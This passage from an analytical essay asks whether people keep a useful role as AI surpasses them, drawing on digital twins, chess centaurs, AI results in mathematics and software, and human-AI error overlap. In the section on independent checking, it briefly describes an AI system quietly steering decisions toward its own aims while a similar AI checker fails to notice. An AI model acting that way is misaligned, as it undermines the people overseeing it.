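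An AI system might nevertheless learn to predict her choice, perhaps more reliably than she could describe her own priorities. Researchers are already building "digital twins", AI models of particular people that answer questions as those people would. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers compared pairs of policies from a list of 67, all taken from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. Six language models, now several generations old, predicted the volunteers' choices between policies they hadn't yet judged. The models tended to beat a rule that assumed left-wing voters always prefer Lula's policies and right-wing voters always prefer Bolsonaro's. This rule is easy to beat because it uses only one fact about each voter. Still, a digital twin could predict a voter's choices on hundreds of proposals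 that the voter would never have time to read.

More detailed twins do better. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that gave a model more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. The twins predicted further answers with 71.7% accuracy. That was about 88% of the score people got when they answered the same questions again, which implies that people matched their own earlier answers only about 82% of the time.

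These results are weaker evidence about the cancer patient than they seem. When Wang and colleagues tested twins on 12 behavioural studies, the twins often reproduced the average result but were little help in identifying which people differed from it. Shuffling a set of perfect predictions among the participants would have a similar effect, leaving the average unchanged but making the predictions uninformative about any one person. A twin might correctly predict that most patients like her prefer to go home without being able to predict whether she does. Newer models and more background information helped on some measures but not reliably. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found a similar weakness in predictions about work. The twins overestimated how much people cared about an employer's sustainability and underestimated how much they cared about career development.

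This evidence applies to today's twins. An assistant that had talked with the patient every day for ten years would have far more information, so the claim that AI can't predict preferences is a poor basis for a permanent human role.

Good predictions would clearly help in some cases. Between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital can't decide for themselves when a key decision is due, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. A relative usually has to guess what the patient would have wanted. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* reports that relatives and other stand-ins often guess wrong and find the task very stressful. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that they do no better than chance. If an AI system did better, it would be hard to justify relying on the relative's guess alone.

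In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that language models trained on a patient's digital records face a dilemma. If the records show what the patient wanted, the family and doctors can read them directly. If they don't, the model will produce a plausible answer that at best reflects what similar people want. The dilemma is less convincing when the evidence is scattered across years of messages, because no relative could read them all in time. A tool that found the relevant messages and showed them to the family would avoid both problems.

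If the patient is awake and able to decide, the case for her role is much stronger, and it holds even if the AI is accurate, because predicting that she would agree to a treatment is different from her agreeing to it. A surgeon who operated on her without asking, because software had predicted her consent with 99% confidence, would wrong her even if the prediction was right. People also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that were hard to predict.

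Prediction has another problem if the AI also influences what people want. Gutoreva and colleagues argue that AI systems increasingly select what people see before they begin to deliberate. An assistant that spent years steering someone towards certain options could predict her choices very well partly because it had helped to form them, so its accuracy would be poor evidence that it served her values.

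Public decisions add the difficulty of combining many people's preferences. On large online platforms for public debate, nobody can vote on every comment, so AI can predict the missing votes. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, found that these predicted votes can exaggerate, hide or reorder support for a proposal, and that accuracy alone is a poor test. Suppose the health board's AI predicts 95% of residents' views on the stroke unit correctly. If most of its errors concern the few residents who live far from a hospital, it could still hide the strongest objection to the plan.

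Better prediction by AI weakens the claim that people must take part in decisions because only they have the necessary knowledge. It does much less to weaken the claim that people have a right to decide about their own lives. But a society could accept this moral claim and still fail to act on it.

### Independent judgement catches errors

People can also be useful for checking an AI's work, even if they make more mistakes than the AI. This argument assumes that every AI system is sometimes wrong, and that people tend to be wrong on different cases. If so, a human reviewer will notice some errors that the AI can't detect itself. The results from Shi and colleagues give this some support, because a model's errors overlapped less with people's errors than with those of a rival model.

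Even when doctors and an AI make different errors, having doctors review the AI's choices helps only if someone can find out which disagreements are real AI errors, for example by ordering another test. In the earlier invented example, the AI chooses the right treatment 90% of the time and doctors do so 70% of the time. Assume that their errors are independent. Among 1,000 patients, the AI would choose wrongly for 100. Doctors who overruled it at every disagreement would correct 70 of those errors but introduce 270 new ones among the other 900 patients. Experiments on combined accuracy would have to test whether people can identify the AI's errors in practice.

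The more serious objection is that the checker could be another AI. A health service could buy a second system from a different company, trained on different data. If its errors overlapped with the first system's as little as a doctor's do, and it made fewer than the doctor, it would be a better checker. It would also never get tired. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that people will keep some value as "verifiers of last resort", because unchecked AI work can create legal liability. But it describes people's advantage in unfamiliar situations, where nobody knows the odds, as "strictly provisional", since AI systems may learn to simulate situations they have never encountered.

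A human check is most valuable for errors that all the available AI systems share. The systems might all have learned from the same flawed research, for instance, or share a weakness that an attacker has found. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes a subtler case, in which an AI system's own aims gradually influence decisions that people believe they are directing. A second AI with similar aims might not recognise this as a problem.

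In these cases, people serve as insurance. A hospital might keep a few doctors who can diagnose without AI, just as it keeps a generator, and accept that most of their reviews will find nothing wrong. The role could outlast the doctors' advantage in accuracy, as long as a shared AI failure remained likely enough to justify the cost. But the role would be small, the doctors would have to maintain skills they rarely used, and administrators would be tempted to cut its budget after several years without a failure.

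### Comparative advantage

An economic argument seems to promise people a role no matter how good AI becomes:

1. AI capacity is limited, so an hour that an AI system spends on one task is an hour it can't spend on another.
2. People give up less by doing some tasks than the AI would.
3. Total output is higher when people do those tasks and the AI does the others.

Econlib, an economics website, applies this to radiology. An AI system reads scans, while the radiologist talks to the patient and decides whether an abnormality needs treatment. Using AI for the conversation would be wasteful, because the same computing power could read thousands of scans.

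Here is an invented example with numbers. The AI is far better than the person at both tasks:

| | Diagnoses in an hour | Patient interviews in an hour | Diagnoses given up for each interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

For each interview, the person gives up half a diagnosis and the AI gives up two diagnoses, so the person has the comparative advantage in interviews.

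Suppose a clinic has 10 hours of AI time and needs 250 interviews. The AI needs five hours for the interviews and can do 500 diagnoses in the other five. If a person spends 10 hours doing diagnoses alongside it, the total rises to 510 diagnoses. If the person does interviews instead, the AI has 20 fewer to do and can use the time saved for 40 more diagnoses, which brings the total to 540. The theory is right that the person can help, and that they help most by interviewing patients.

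But the help is worth very little. In an hour, the person does two interviews, which would take the AI 0.04 hours, or 2.4 minutes. If the clinic can buy more AI time at c dollars an hour, it has no financial reason to pay the person more than

0.04 × c

dollars an hour. If AI time costs $10 an hour, the person's hour is worth 40 cents. For the person to earn $20 an hour, AI time would have to cost $500 an hour. And if 0.04 × c is less than it costs to keep a person alive, it is cheaper to expand the AI than to support the person, and the person has no economic role at all.

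The example also shows that the work gives the interviewers little influence. If they went on strike, the clinic could replace each hour of their labour with 2.4 minutes of computing.

### Scarce computing power, scarce land

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, sets out the general theory for an economy in which AI can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes essential work, such as producing food and energy, from work that the economy can grow without. If AI did only some of the essential tasks and people did the rest, AI's output would keep growing while people's output stayed the same, so the economy would gain from moving some AI capacity to the people's tasks. AI therefore eventually takes part in all essential work, and no one can earn more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them.

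The clinic example shows why people's share of the economy then shrinks. With 10 hours of AI time, the person adds 40 diagnoses to 500, an increase of 8%. With 1,000 hours of AI time and the same 250 interviews, the person still adds 40, but to 99,500, an increase of 0.04%. Restrepo concludes that wages stay above zero while labour's share of income falls towards zero. If half of all workers stopped working, output in his model would barely change, whereas today the economy would collapse.

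*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a blog post by the economics writer Noah Smith, is more hopeful. In its example, a certain amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The AI is five times as productive a doctor, but it would produce $1,000 more as an engineer, so the human gets the medical job. Smith argues that cheaper AI won't change this, because a richer society will want more from AI and AI's time will become more valuable. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, the value of extra computing power settles at a fixed level, which limits wages.

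Restrepo finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AI if computing power and human skill were the only scarce resources, because people could otherwise do better by setting up a separate economy without AI. This result may not hold in practice, since people also need land and energy, which AI systems can use too. Smith accepts this and compares people to horses, whose numbers fell after motor vehicles arrived, partly because city land had more profitable uses than stables. Smith therefore favours legal limits on the land and energy that data centres can use. If the human role depends on such limits, comparative advantage can't guarantee it, because a legislature could repeal them.

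Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* is more pessimistic. If AI can replace workers completely, the minimum cost of labour becomes the cost of running the AI, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person. The article puts the chance that wages will fall below what people need to survive at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years. These are one researcher's rough guesses, but the underlying logic is sound, because comparative advantage shows only that trade makes both sides better off than they would be without it. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* similarly argues that the principle can't be used to predict how many jobs there will be, what they will pay or who will receive most of the gains.

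People might keep physical work for longer. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one assumption in Restrepo's model because moving and handling objects can take far more computing power than mathematics or logic. If the difference is large enough, people could keep some essential physical jobs for a very long time. This would do more to protect their pay than to protect their part in decisions. For example, a porter who moves patients according to an AI system's instructions has a secure job in this model but contributes nothing to the choice of treatment.

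A better defence is that some services are valuable partly because a person provides them. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the economist Alex Imas called these services the "relational sector" and argued that they will stay scarce because people are scarce. If patients want to talk to a human being, 50 interviews with an AI can't replace two with a nurse, and the figure of 0.04 hours no longer applies.

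Restrepo doubts that this preference would hold if the difference in quality were large enough. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". Most probably wouldn't, because they mainly want the child to recover. People might feel differently about a court, where being judged by another person can matter to them regardless of the verdict. Restrepo lists judicial work among the tasks that growth doesn't depend on and that may therefore stay with people. But he lists decision-making in general among the essential tasks that AI will take over. A country could therefore keep its human judges while AI made most of the other decisions.

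## The case that shared roles are a passing phase, and the record in chess, mathematics and software

People who hold the third view accept that humans and AI can do better together than apart, but think this lasts only while the two have similar abilities. They expect the human contribution to shrink as AI improves, until people add nothing or do harm by getting in the way.

The essayist Gwern Branwen divides AI's progress at a task into four phases, which the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge quotes. AI starts out "subhuman", becomes "human" when it can match many people, and becomes "superhuman" when it beats the best of them, though the best person using the best tools may still beat it. In the last phase, "ultrahuman", nobody can improve the AI's results, so no complementarity gain is possible. Branwen expected this phase to arrive quickly. According to avturchin's (2018) summary in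 *Gwern about centaurs*, he saw no chance of a useful human-machine pairing lasting more than ten years.

### Why better AI leaves less for people to fix

The argument doesn't require people to get worse at anything. In another invented example, a doctor reviews the treatments that an AI system chooses. She corrects half of its errors and wrongly changes 2% of its right answers. Her skill is the same in every row of this table:

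| AI accuracy | Errors she corrects per 1,000 patients | Right answers she spoils | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 18 | 32 more patients treated correctly |
| 96% | 20 | 19 | 1 more |
| 99% | 5 | 20 | 15 fewer |

In general, suppose the AI is wrong in a fraction e of cases. The reviewer corrects a fraction c of those errors and spoils a fraction f of the right answers. Her review helps only if

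c × e > f × (1 − e)

When the AI is 90% accurate, c has to be more than nine times f, and at 99% it has to be more than 99 times f. If the doctor overrules the AI only when she is very sure, f falls, but she also misses more of the AI's errors. The errors that a better AI still makes may also be harder to spot. However well reviewers do in experiments now, they have to keep improving to stay useful as the AI improves.

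### Whether human work moves elsewhere

The usual reply is that human work moves to new tasks. If AI makes one step of a job quick, the next step becomes the bottleneck, and an hour spent on it becomes more valuable. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue that people should stop competing with AI on output and turn to specifying what they want, verifying the results and overseeing the system. They concede that this shift is barely visible so far in labour-market data.

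The reply supports a lasting role only if something keeps AI from soon taking over the new task as well. People might keep the task because the results would be worse without them (ability), because a law or institution reserves it for people (authority), or because people want a human being to do it (preference). Better AI directly threatens only the roles that rest on ability.

Lists of things that people do better than AI have gone out of date. Margondai and colleagues' list from July 2026 includes ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles. The best AI systems scored under 5% on it when it came out in 2025 and were still far behind people at the end of that year. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to the test's makers, quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Margondai and colleagues found that where AI has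 overtaken experts, it has typically gone from well below expert level to at or above it in one or two years.

Fields where AI has already taken the lead are a better guide to whether people will find something else to do, because a single test can't show that. Of these fields, chess has the longest record.

### Chess

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which both players could consult a chess program, or engine, during the game. Freestyle tournaments allowed any mix of people and machines. Players call a human-computer team a centaur.

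The first of a series of large freestyle tournaments, held in 2005, made centaurs famous. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* reported at the time that three grandmasters with computers and human helpers had eliminated nearly all the opponents that relied mainly on machines. But the winner was ZackS, a team of outsiders who knew a lot about chess software.

*Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players in ordinary chess, in centaur chess, and in engine tournaments, where the engine chooses every move but a person selects and tunes it. Skill at ordinary chess stopped predicting success once engines were involved. Success depended instead on a separate skill at working with engines, which good chess players were no more likely, or even less likely, to have.

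This is some of the best evidence that human work can move to a new task, but it doesn't show that the work made play stronger. If everyone uses an engine, some people will use it better than others, and all of them might still do worse than an engine playing alone.

The computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared centaurs with engines in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a 2013 study. He used a newer and stronger engine to judge 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008, and about as many by engines playing alone in the same years. Centaurs had 42 of the 50 best scores for choosing the same moves as the newer engine, but they did slightly worse than the engines on the average size of their errors. The second comparison was a little unfair to the centaurs, because the engines that did best on it came from test matches with more thinking time than most of the freestyle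 games, but even allowing for this, the human advantage was modest.

How much people added to an engine's play also depended on the time allowed. In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that people had for some time added nothing in games lasting a minute or less. In 90-minute games, the best centaurs were ahead of the engines around 2008, but by 2013 some players thought this was no longer true. People could still help when they had a day for each move. Cowen listed several ways they did this, such as managing the clock and preparing traps in the opening. He expected one of them to last especially well, which was to notice where two engines disagreed and have both analyse the position more deeply.

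In a 2014 game, a centaur player had a winning queen move, but several engines rated the position as a draw, and he trusted them. One engine later took 80 minutes to rate the winning move even slightly higher than the others, while another found it in three. A person who knew which engine to use, and when to wait, could have won.

The game comes from Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, a report on a tournament with 30 participants and about 90 minutes of thinking time per player. It includes the best head-to-head record of the period. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had played 96 games against engines playing alone:

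| Engine | Centaur wins | Draws | Engine wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 14 | 26 | 8 |
| A private engine on very powerful hardware | 4 | 22 | 4 |
| Houdini | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Komodo | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 24 | 59 | 13 |

The centaurs beat the engines by 53.5 points to 42.5. If centaurs and engines had been equally likely to win each game that wasn't drawn, a gap this large would still have appeared about one time in ten. The centaurs also had White, which moves first, in 54 of the 96 games, and 20 of their 24 wins came with White. Nickel concluded that their advantage came mainly from the opening, which people can prepare before the game. The private engine scored evenly against them, which suggests that extra computing power could make up for the missing human. A centaur team called Intagrand won the tournament with 20.5 points from 29 games (*Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*,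 The Week in Chess, 2014), but most entrants were centaurs.

An engine won a similar tournament in 2017, and the best centaur came third. One tournament proves little, but the result fits the trend. A machine has even taken over choosing between engines, the task that Cowen expected to last. That choice became worthwhile again because strong engines had different styles, and Cowen reported in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) that a program now makes it.

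For games of an hour or two, people therefore probably stopped adding strength between 2008 and 2017, and most likely after 2014. The date is less clear for correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes winning the 32nd world championship with two more wins than losses, whereas an earlier champion had twelve more wins than losses. One of Edwards's wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Strong tournaments now regularly end without a win, and ten players shared the next world title.

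The draws show that any remaining human advantage is too small to win many games, but they don't quite prove that the human contribution had fallen to zero by 2020, as The Algorithmic Bridge claims. If both sides play almost perfectly, neither can win, even if one has a person who understands the position better. Edwards thinks people may still plan further ahead than engines in blocked positions, where little changes for dozens of moves. In one of his championship games he saw such a plan, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50.

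In theory a centaur should never be worse than its engine, since anyone can match an engine by copying its moves, as a commenter pointed out on *We Are the God of the Gaps (a little poem)*, a blog post by the computer scientist Aaronson. Branwen replied that even a player who only copies does slightly worse than the engine, because centaur players have lost games by entering the wrong move. Edwards benefited from a mistake of roughly this kind.

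People still have roles in chess, but hardly any of them depend on ability. The correspondence federation's role depends on its authority to decide the rules, and in 2023 it considered a new tiebreak to encourage more competitive play. Playing, by far the most visible role, depends on people's preferences. In 2026 Magnus Carlsen won a world championship for people playing without engines. He won the third of the four games from a lost position, and FIDE (2026), the international chess federation, called that game decisive. A good engine would not have let him back into the game, which is one reason people would rather watch him play another human.

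### Mathematics in 2026

In chess, people could still clearly help computers play better for about 20 years after Deep Blue's victory. AI has advanced much faster in mathematics. In February 2026, the blog Computational Complexity compared AI to an early-career graduate student, good at searching the literature and writing up proofs. It quoted the Fields Medalist Martin Hairer, who thought mathematics was "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no language model produce a genuinely new idea. The blog agreed but warned that this could change quickly.

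In May an AI model disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, followed in September. On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 other open problems. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) lists these results as background to its survey of young mathematicians.

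Two results from the autumn show how little of the work people now need to do. One concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem. Given a list of conditions, each of which can be satisfied in three ways, the task is to find out whether some assignment of true or false to n variables satisfies them all. There are 2ⁿ possible assignments. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, any algorithm would need exponentially many steps on the hardest cases, at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c greater than zero. Computer scientists had relied on this hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard.

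OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

The other result concerns the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method takes about n log n operations for n measurements. On 6 October OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that needs very slightly fewer (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). On 24 November it proved that, in the standard model of such calculations, about n√(log n) operations are enough and no method can use fewer (Maier 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*). For a million measurements, the factor that multiplies n falls from about 20 to about 4.5,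 ignoring constants.

People had posed both questions decades before AI found the new algorithms. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, confirmed the refutation and the November result. People still did much of the explaining. Fortnow (2026) noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs of the 3-SAT result within days. Eight months earlier, Computational Complexity, the blog he co-writes, was still comparing AI to a student.

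Of these four tasks, people have clearly lost their advantage in finding proofs. They keep a small role in checking them, because Lean can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. That role depends on ability, and AI could probably learn it. Choosing problems depends partly on taste. Open problems are ones that somebody already thought worth asking, so AI companies could work through hundreds of them without deciding what mathematics is for. But those companies also decide how to use their computing power, so some of the authority over what to solve next may be moving from mathematicians to them.

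Explaining is harder to classify. Brandenberger and colleagues use the phrase "proof digestion" for the work that takes a proof from being checked to being deeply understood by the community, such as giving talks, writing surveys and contributing to textbooks. An AI system could write a good survey, but it can't understand a proof on a mathematician's behalf. If people want human beings to understand mathematics, some people will have to study it, even if their study never helps to prove anything. This role depends on a preference for human understanding, and somebody has to be willing to pay for it.

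### What young mathematicians expect

In a survey of young mathematicians by Brandenberger and colleagues, 69.9% of the 266 who answered the question said the probability that they would stay in academic mathematics had fallen over the last couple of months. The survey ran from 17 September to 8 October 2026 and drew 268 respondents from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85% were graduate students and the rest held postdoctoral posts.

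Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI's release of 6 October, so the figure may now be higher. But it isn't a reliable estimate for young mathematicians in general. The survey spread through departmental mailing lists and group chats, and people worried about AI may have been keener to reply. Brandenberger and colleagues describe it as an informal temperature check. A fall in the probability could also range from a small drop, such as from 90% to 85%, to a decision to leave.

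The written answers better show what people expect to happen to their work. Several respondents expected human mathematicians to lose funding even if they were still useful. One imagined an administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI use and a $40,000 grant for a postdoc, and did not trust the administrator to choose well. Another thought it equally plausible that demand for mathematicians would rise, because it would take more of them to keep up with AI. One expected the human role to shrink from solving and explaining to explaining alone, and thought teaching would offer more secure jobs.

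Others said they disliked the new work. One would rather leave than do a "maximum AI" version of mathematics, even if they could compete. This weakens the reply that human work simply moves to new tasks, because people who were good at the old task may not want the new one or be good at it. Krakowski and colleagues found the same mismatch among chess players.

If AI does all the simple research projects, fewer people may become able to do the harder work of judging and explaining AI's results. One respondent's first paper came from a simple but tedious calculation that an older student needed. AI could now do it easily, but the respondent learned a lot from it and gained a mentor.

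### Software and research

AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026) takes the 90% figure from the company's securities filing of October 2026. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line.

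If output rose 45-fold and people still wrote nearly a tenth of it, each engineer would be writing about four times as much code by hand as in 2024, which is slightly odd. The volume of code is probably a poor measure of work. But the figures show how a person's share can fall sharply without their own output falling.

Nobody can read 45 times as much code as carefully as before, so engineers must either skim it or leave much of the checking to other programs. Their role as reviewers rests partly on ability, because they know what the company needs, and partly on authority, because the company makes them responsible for what it releases. They could easily keep that authority after they stop reading the code carefully.

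Leading research is a better test than writing code because it includes deciding what to try. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. If these estimates are even roughly right, the lead in this work is shifting from people to AI over a matter of months.

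The 26% warrants caution because it relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that AI models tended to prefer their own output to better human work. A model with that bias might also give AI too much credit for leading a project.

Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They did better on more clearly defined tasks, and two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor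 would.

For now, people have a role in research because they can notice when a first attempt isn't good enough and see which of twenty results matters. Epoch AI's standard is demanding, and one organisation's tasks can't represent all research, but it found failures that an ordinary benchmark would tend to miss.

The passing-phase view predicts that these advantages will shrink, as the human advantage in chess did, first on short tasks and then on longer ones. There is some evidence for this. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison in which AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts on research engineering when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high when both had 32 hours. They also cite an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019. That success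 rate is too low for most jobs, and the tasks AI can complete reliably are much shorter. Still, if these trends continue, people will have an advantage on fewer and fewer long projects.

The strongest evidence for the opposing view comes from a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, reported by Codreanu and colleagues (2026) in *AI in Science*. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

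This matches the reply's prediction. A chemist whose AI system suggests fifty promising compounds a week has more reason to spend time in the laboratory. But the survey relies on scientists' own impressions, and it shows where work is piling up rather than who will do it in ten years. People still do much of the testing because machines are clumsy. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. This advantage, too, depends on people being more capable than machines, and robots may catch up. Even if they don't, the chemist could end up like the hospital porter, with a secure job but no part in the decisions.

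### Where nobody keeps score

Chess, proofs and code suit AI well because a computer can check the results. A game has a result, the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects a proof, and software can be run to see whether it works. A developer can therefore let an AI system make millions of attempts and reward the ones that succeed, without asking a person to judge each one. Anyone can also see from these results when a human helper has stopped helping.

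A commenter on avturchin's post objected that nobody should generalise from games with limited options and full information to everything people do. Branwen replied that Kasparov and Cowen had done that when centaurs were winning. This is a fair criticism of Kasparov and Cowen, but it doesn't answer the objection, which applies to pessimism about all human roles now as much as to optimism about them in 2005.

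Medicine is partly like chess, because a biopsy can settle whether a scan showed cancer and AI can learn from the answer. But a high test score can still be misleading. Margondai and colleagues describe a test on 304 difficult published cases in which a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis at least 80% of the time and 21 doctors averaged 20%. The doctors were generalists, and they couldn't use search engines or ask colleagues, as they would at work. For the published cases, somebody had also already examined the patient, asked the right questions and written down the relevant findings.

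Other medical decisions, such as the cancer patient's choice between hospital and home, have no answer that a test could reveal. When treatments can be scored, doctors see only the result of the one they chose, sometimes years later, and luck affects that result. AI may still become much better than doctors at these decisions, but it will have less to learn from, and its lead will be harder to prove.

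Politics is even less like chess, where everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Voters disagree about what a good budget would achieve, and choosing the goal is a large part of the decision. A government also can't rerun a year with a different budget. And its decisions change what people want and how they behave, so even a perfect record of past budgets would be an uncertain guide to the next one.

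Without a score, it is hard to show whether people are still needed, so the lack of one gives human roles only limited protection. In chess, where results are clear, centaurs (teams of a human and a computer) faded because they stopped winning. A health board could keep its role for decades after its members had stopped improving any budget, or lose it while they were still improving them.

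## Whether people still add accuracy when AI is better

Experiments have found many cases in which people are right and an AI that is more accurate overall is wrong. They have also found that people and AI systems working together usually fail to make use of these cases.

### The most that people can add

Overriding an AI improves accuracy only if the overrides fix more errors than they create, as in the earlier example of the reviewing doctor. If every final diagnosis comes from either the doctor or the AI, even a perfect reviewer can't improve accuracy over the AI alone by more than the share of cases where the doctor is right and the AI is wrong. That share can't exceed the AI's error rate.

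Shi and colleagues measured these shares with 416 raters and 3,957 questions. The raters judged, for example, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, and which of two replies a user had preferred. At least three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. Here is how the human answers compared with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic:

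| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

The AI alone scored 65.3%, and the human side was right on another 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always picked the right answer when either side had it would score 78.0%. Exactly one side was right on 28.2% of the questions, and the AI was right on 55% of those. A real chooser would have to pick the right side more than 55% of the time on those questions to beat the AI alone. Choosing by coin toss would lower accuracy to 63.9%.

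The 12.7% is probably higher than it would be in most work, because Shi and colleagues looked for tasks that are hard for AI. They kept only tasks on which a test model scored below 70%, and the most common reason for rejecting a task was that AI already did it too well. The model scored 95.8% on one rejected task, spotting hidden back doors in code. The figure is probably also high because Sonnet 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models.

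The raters, however, were online workers paid about $15 an hour, not subject experts. Specialists might have caught more of the AI's errors. A single reviewer would probably have caught fewer than the panels did, since on cultural knowledge questions the panels of unassisted raters scored 71.0%, while their individual members averaged 60.2%.

### The limit for a 99% accurate AI

If an AI is right 99% of the time, people can add at most one percentage point, and only by being right on every case that it gets wrong. Shi and colleagues' raters were right on about 37% of Sonnet's errors, and they were wrong on about 24% of the questions that Sonnet got right. The table shows what would happen if both rates stayed the same as the AI improved:

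| AI accuracy | Gain if people were right on all its errors | Gain if they were right on 37% of them | Times people would wrongly disagree for each error they could fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65.3% | 34.7 points | 12.7 points | 1.2 |
| 90% | 10 points | 3.7 points | 6 |
| 99% | 1 point | 0.37 points | 64 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 points | 0.04 points | About 650 |

Both gains assume a perfect chooser. At 99%, the chooser would have to find one useful disagreement among 65.

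In practice, the rates would change. The 37% would fall if the remaining errors were harder to spot, and experts would probably reject correct answers much less often than online workers. If doctors rejected only 2% of the AI's correct answers, they would do so about five times for each error they could fix, rather than 64 times.

A small gain in accuracy can still be worthwhile. An AI that reads a million scans a year with 99% accuracy makes 10,000 errors, and correcting 37% of them would help 3,700 patients. Accuracy also weights every error equally. Having doctors check the scans could be worthwhile even if they caught only a few errors, as long as those were the ones most likely to kill someone. But the doctors would have to catch those errors without adding others just as dangerous.

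### How far people and AI make the same errors

Two judges with the same accuracy can be very useful to each other or of no use at all, depending on whether they fail on the same cases. The share of cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong is

(person's accuracy × AI's error rate) − excess overlap

The excess overlap is how much more often people and AI are both wrong than they would be if their errors were independent. Shi and colleagues' raters were wrong on 37.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 34.7%, so if their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on 13.0%. Both were actually wrong on 22.0%, an excess overlap of 9.0 points. Without it, the raters would have been right and Sonnet wrong on 21.7% of the questions, instead of 12.7%.

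Error correlation measures this overlap on a scale from 0 (no excess overlap) to 1 (both sides fail on exactly the same cases). Errors were less correlated between people and a model (0.41) than between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash (0.60), which made people more useful partners than their own accuracy would suggest. On questions that Shi and colleagues set aside for testing, a perfect chooser between the two models would have scored 74.9%, while a perfect chooser between people and one of the models would have scored 78.1% or 79.1%, depending on the model. People also corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight sets of questions.

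This is good evidence that a less accurate judge can be the better partner, but it comes from only two models, and the human answers came from panels. The figure of 0.41 also can't be applied to much better AI. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time and an AI 99% of the time. Even if the doctor is wrong on every case the AI gets wrong, the correlation between their errors is only about 0.15, because the doctor makes many other errors. A low correlation between a strong AI and a weaker person can therefore occur even when the person has nothing to add.

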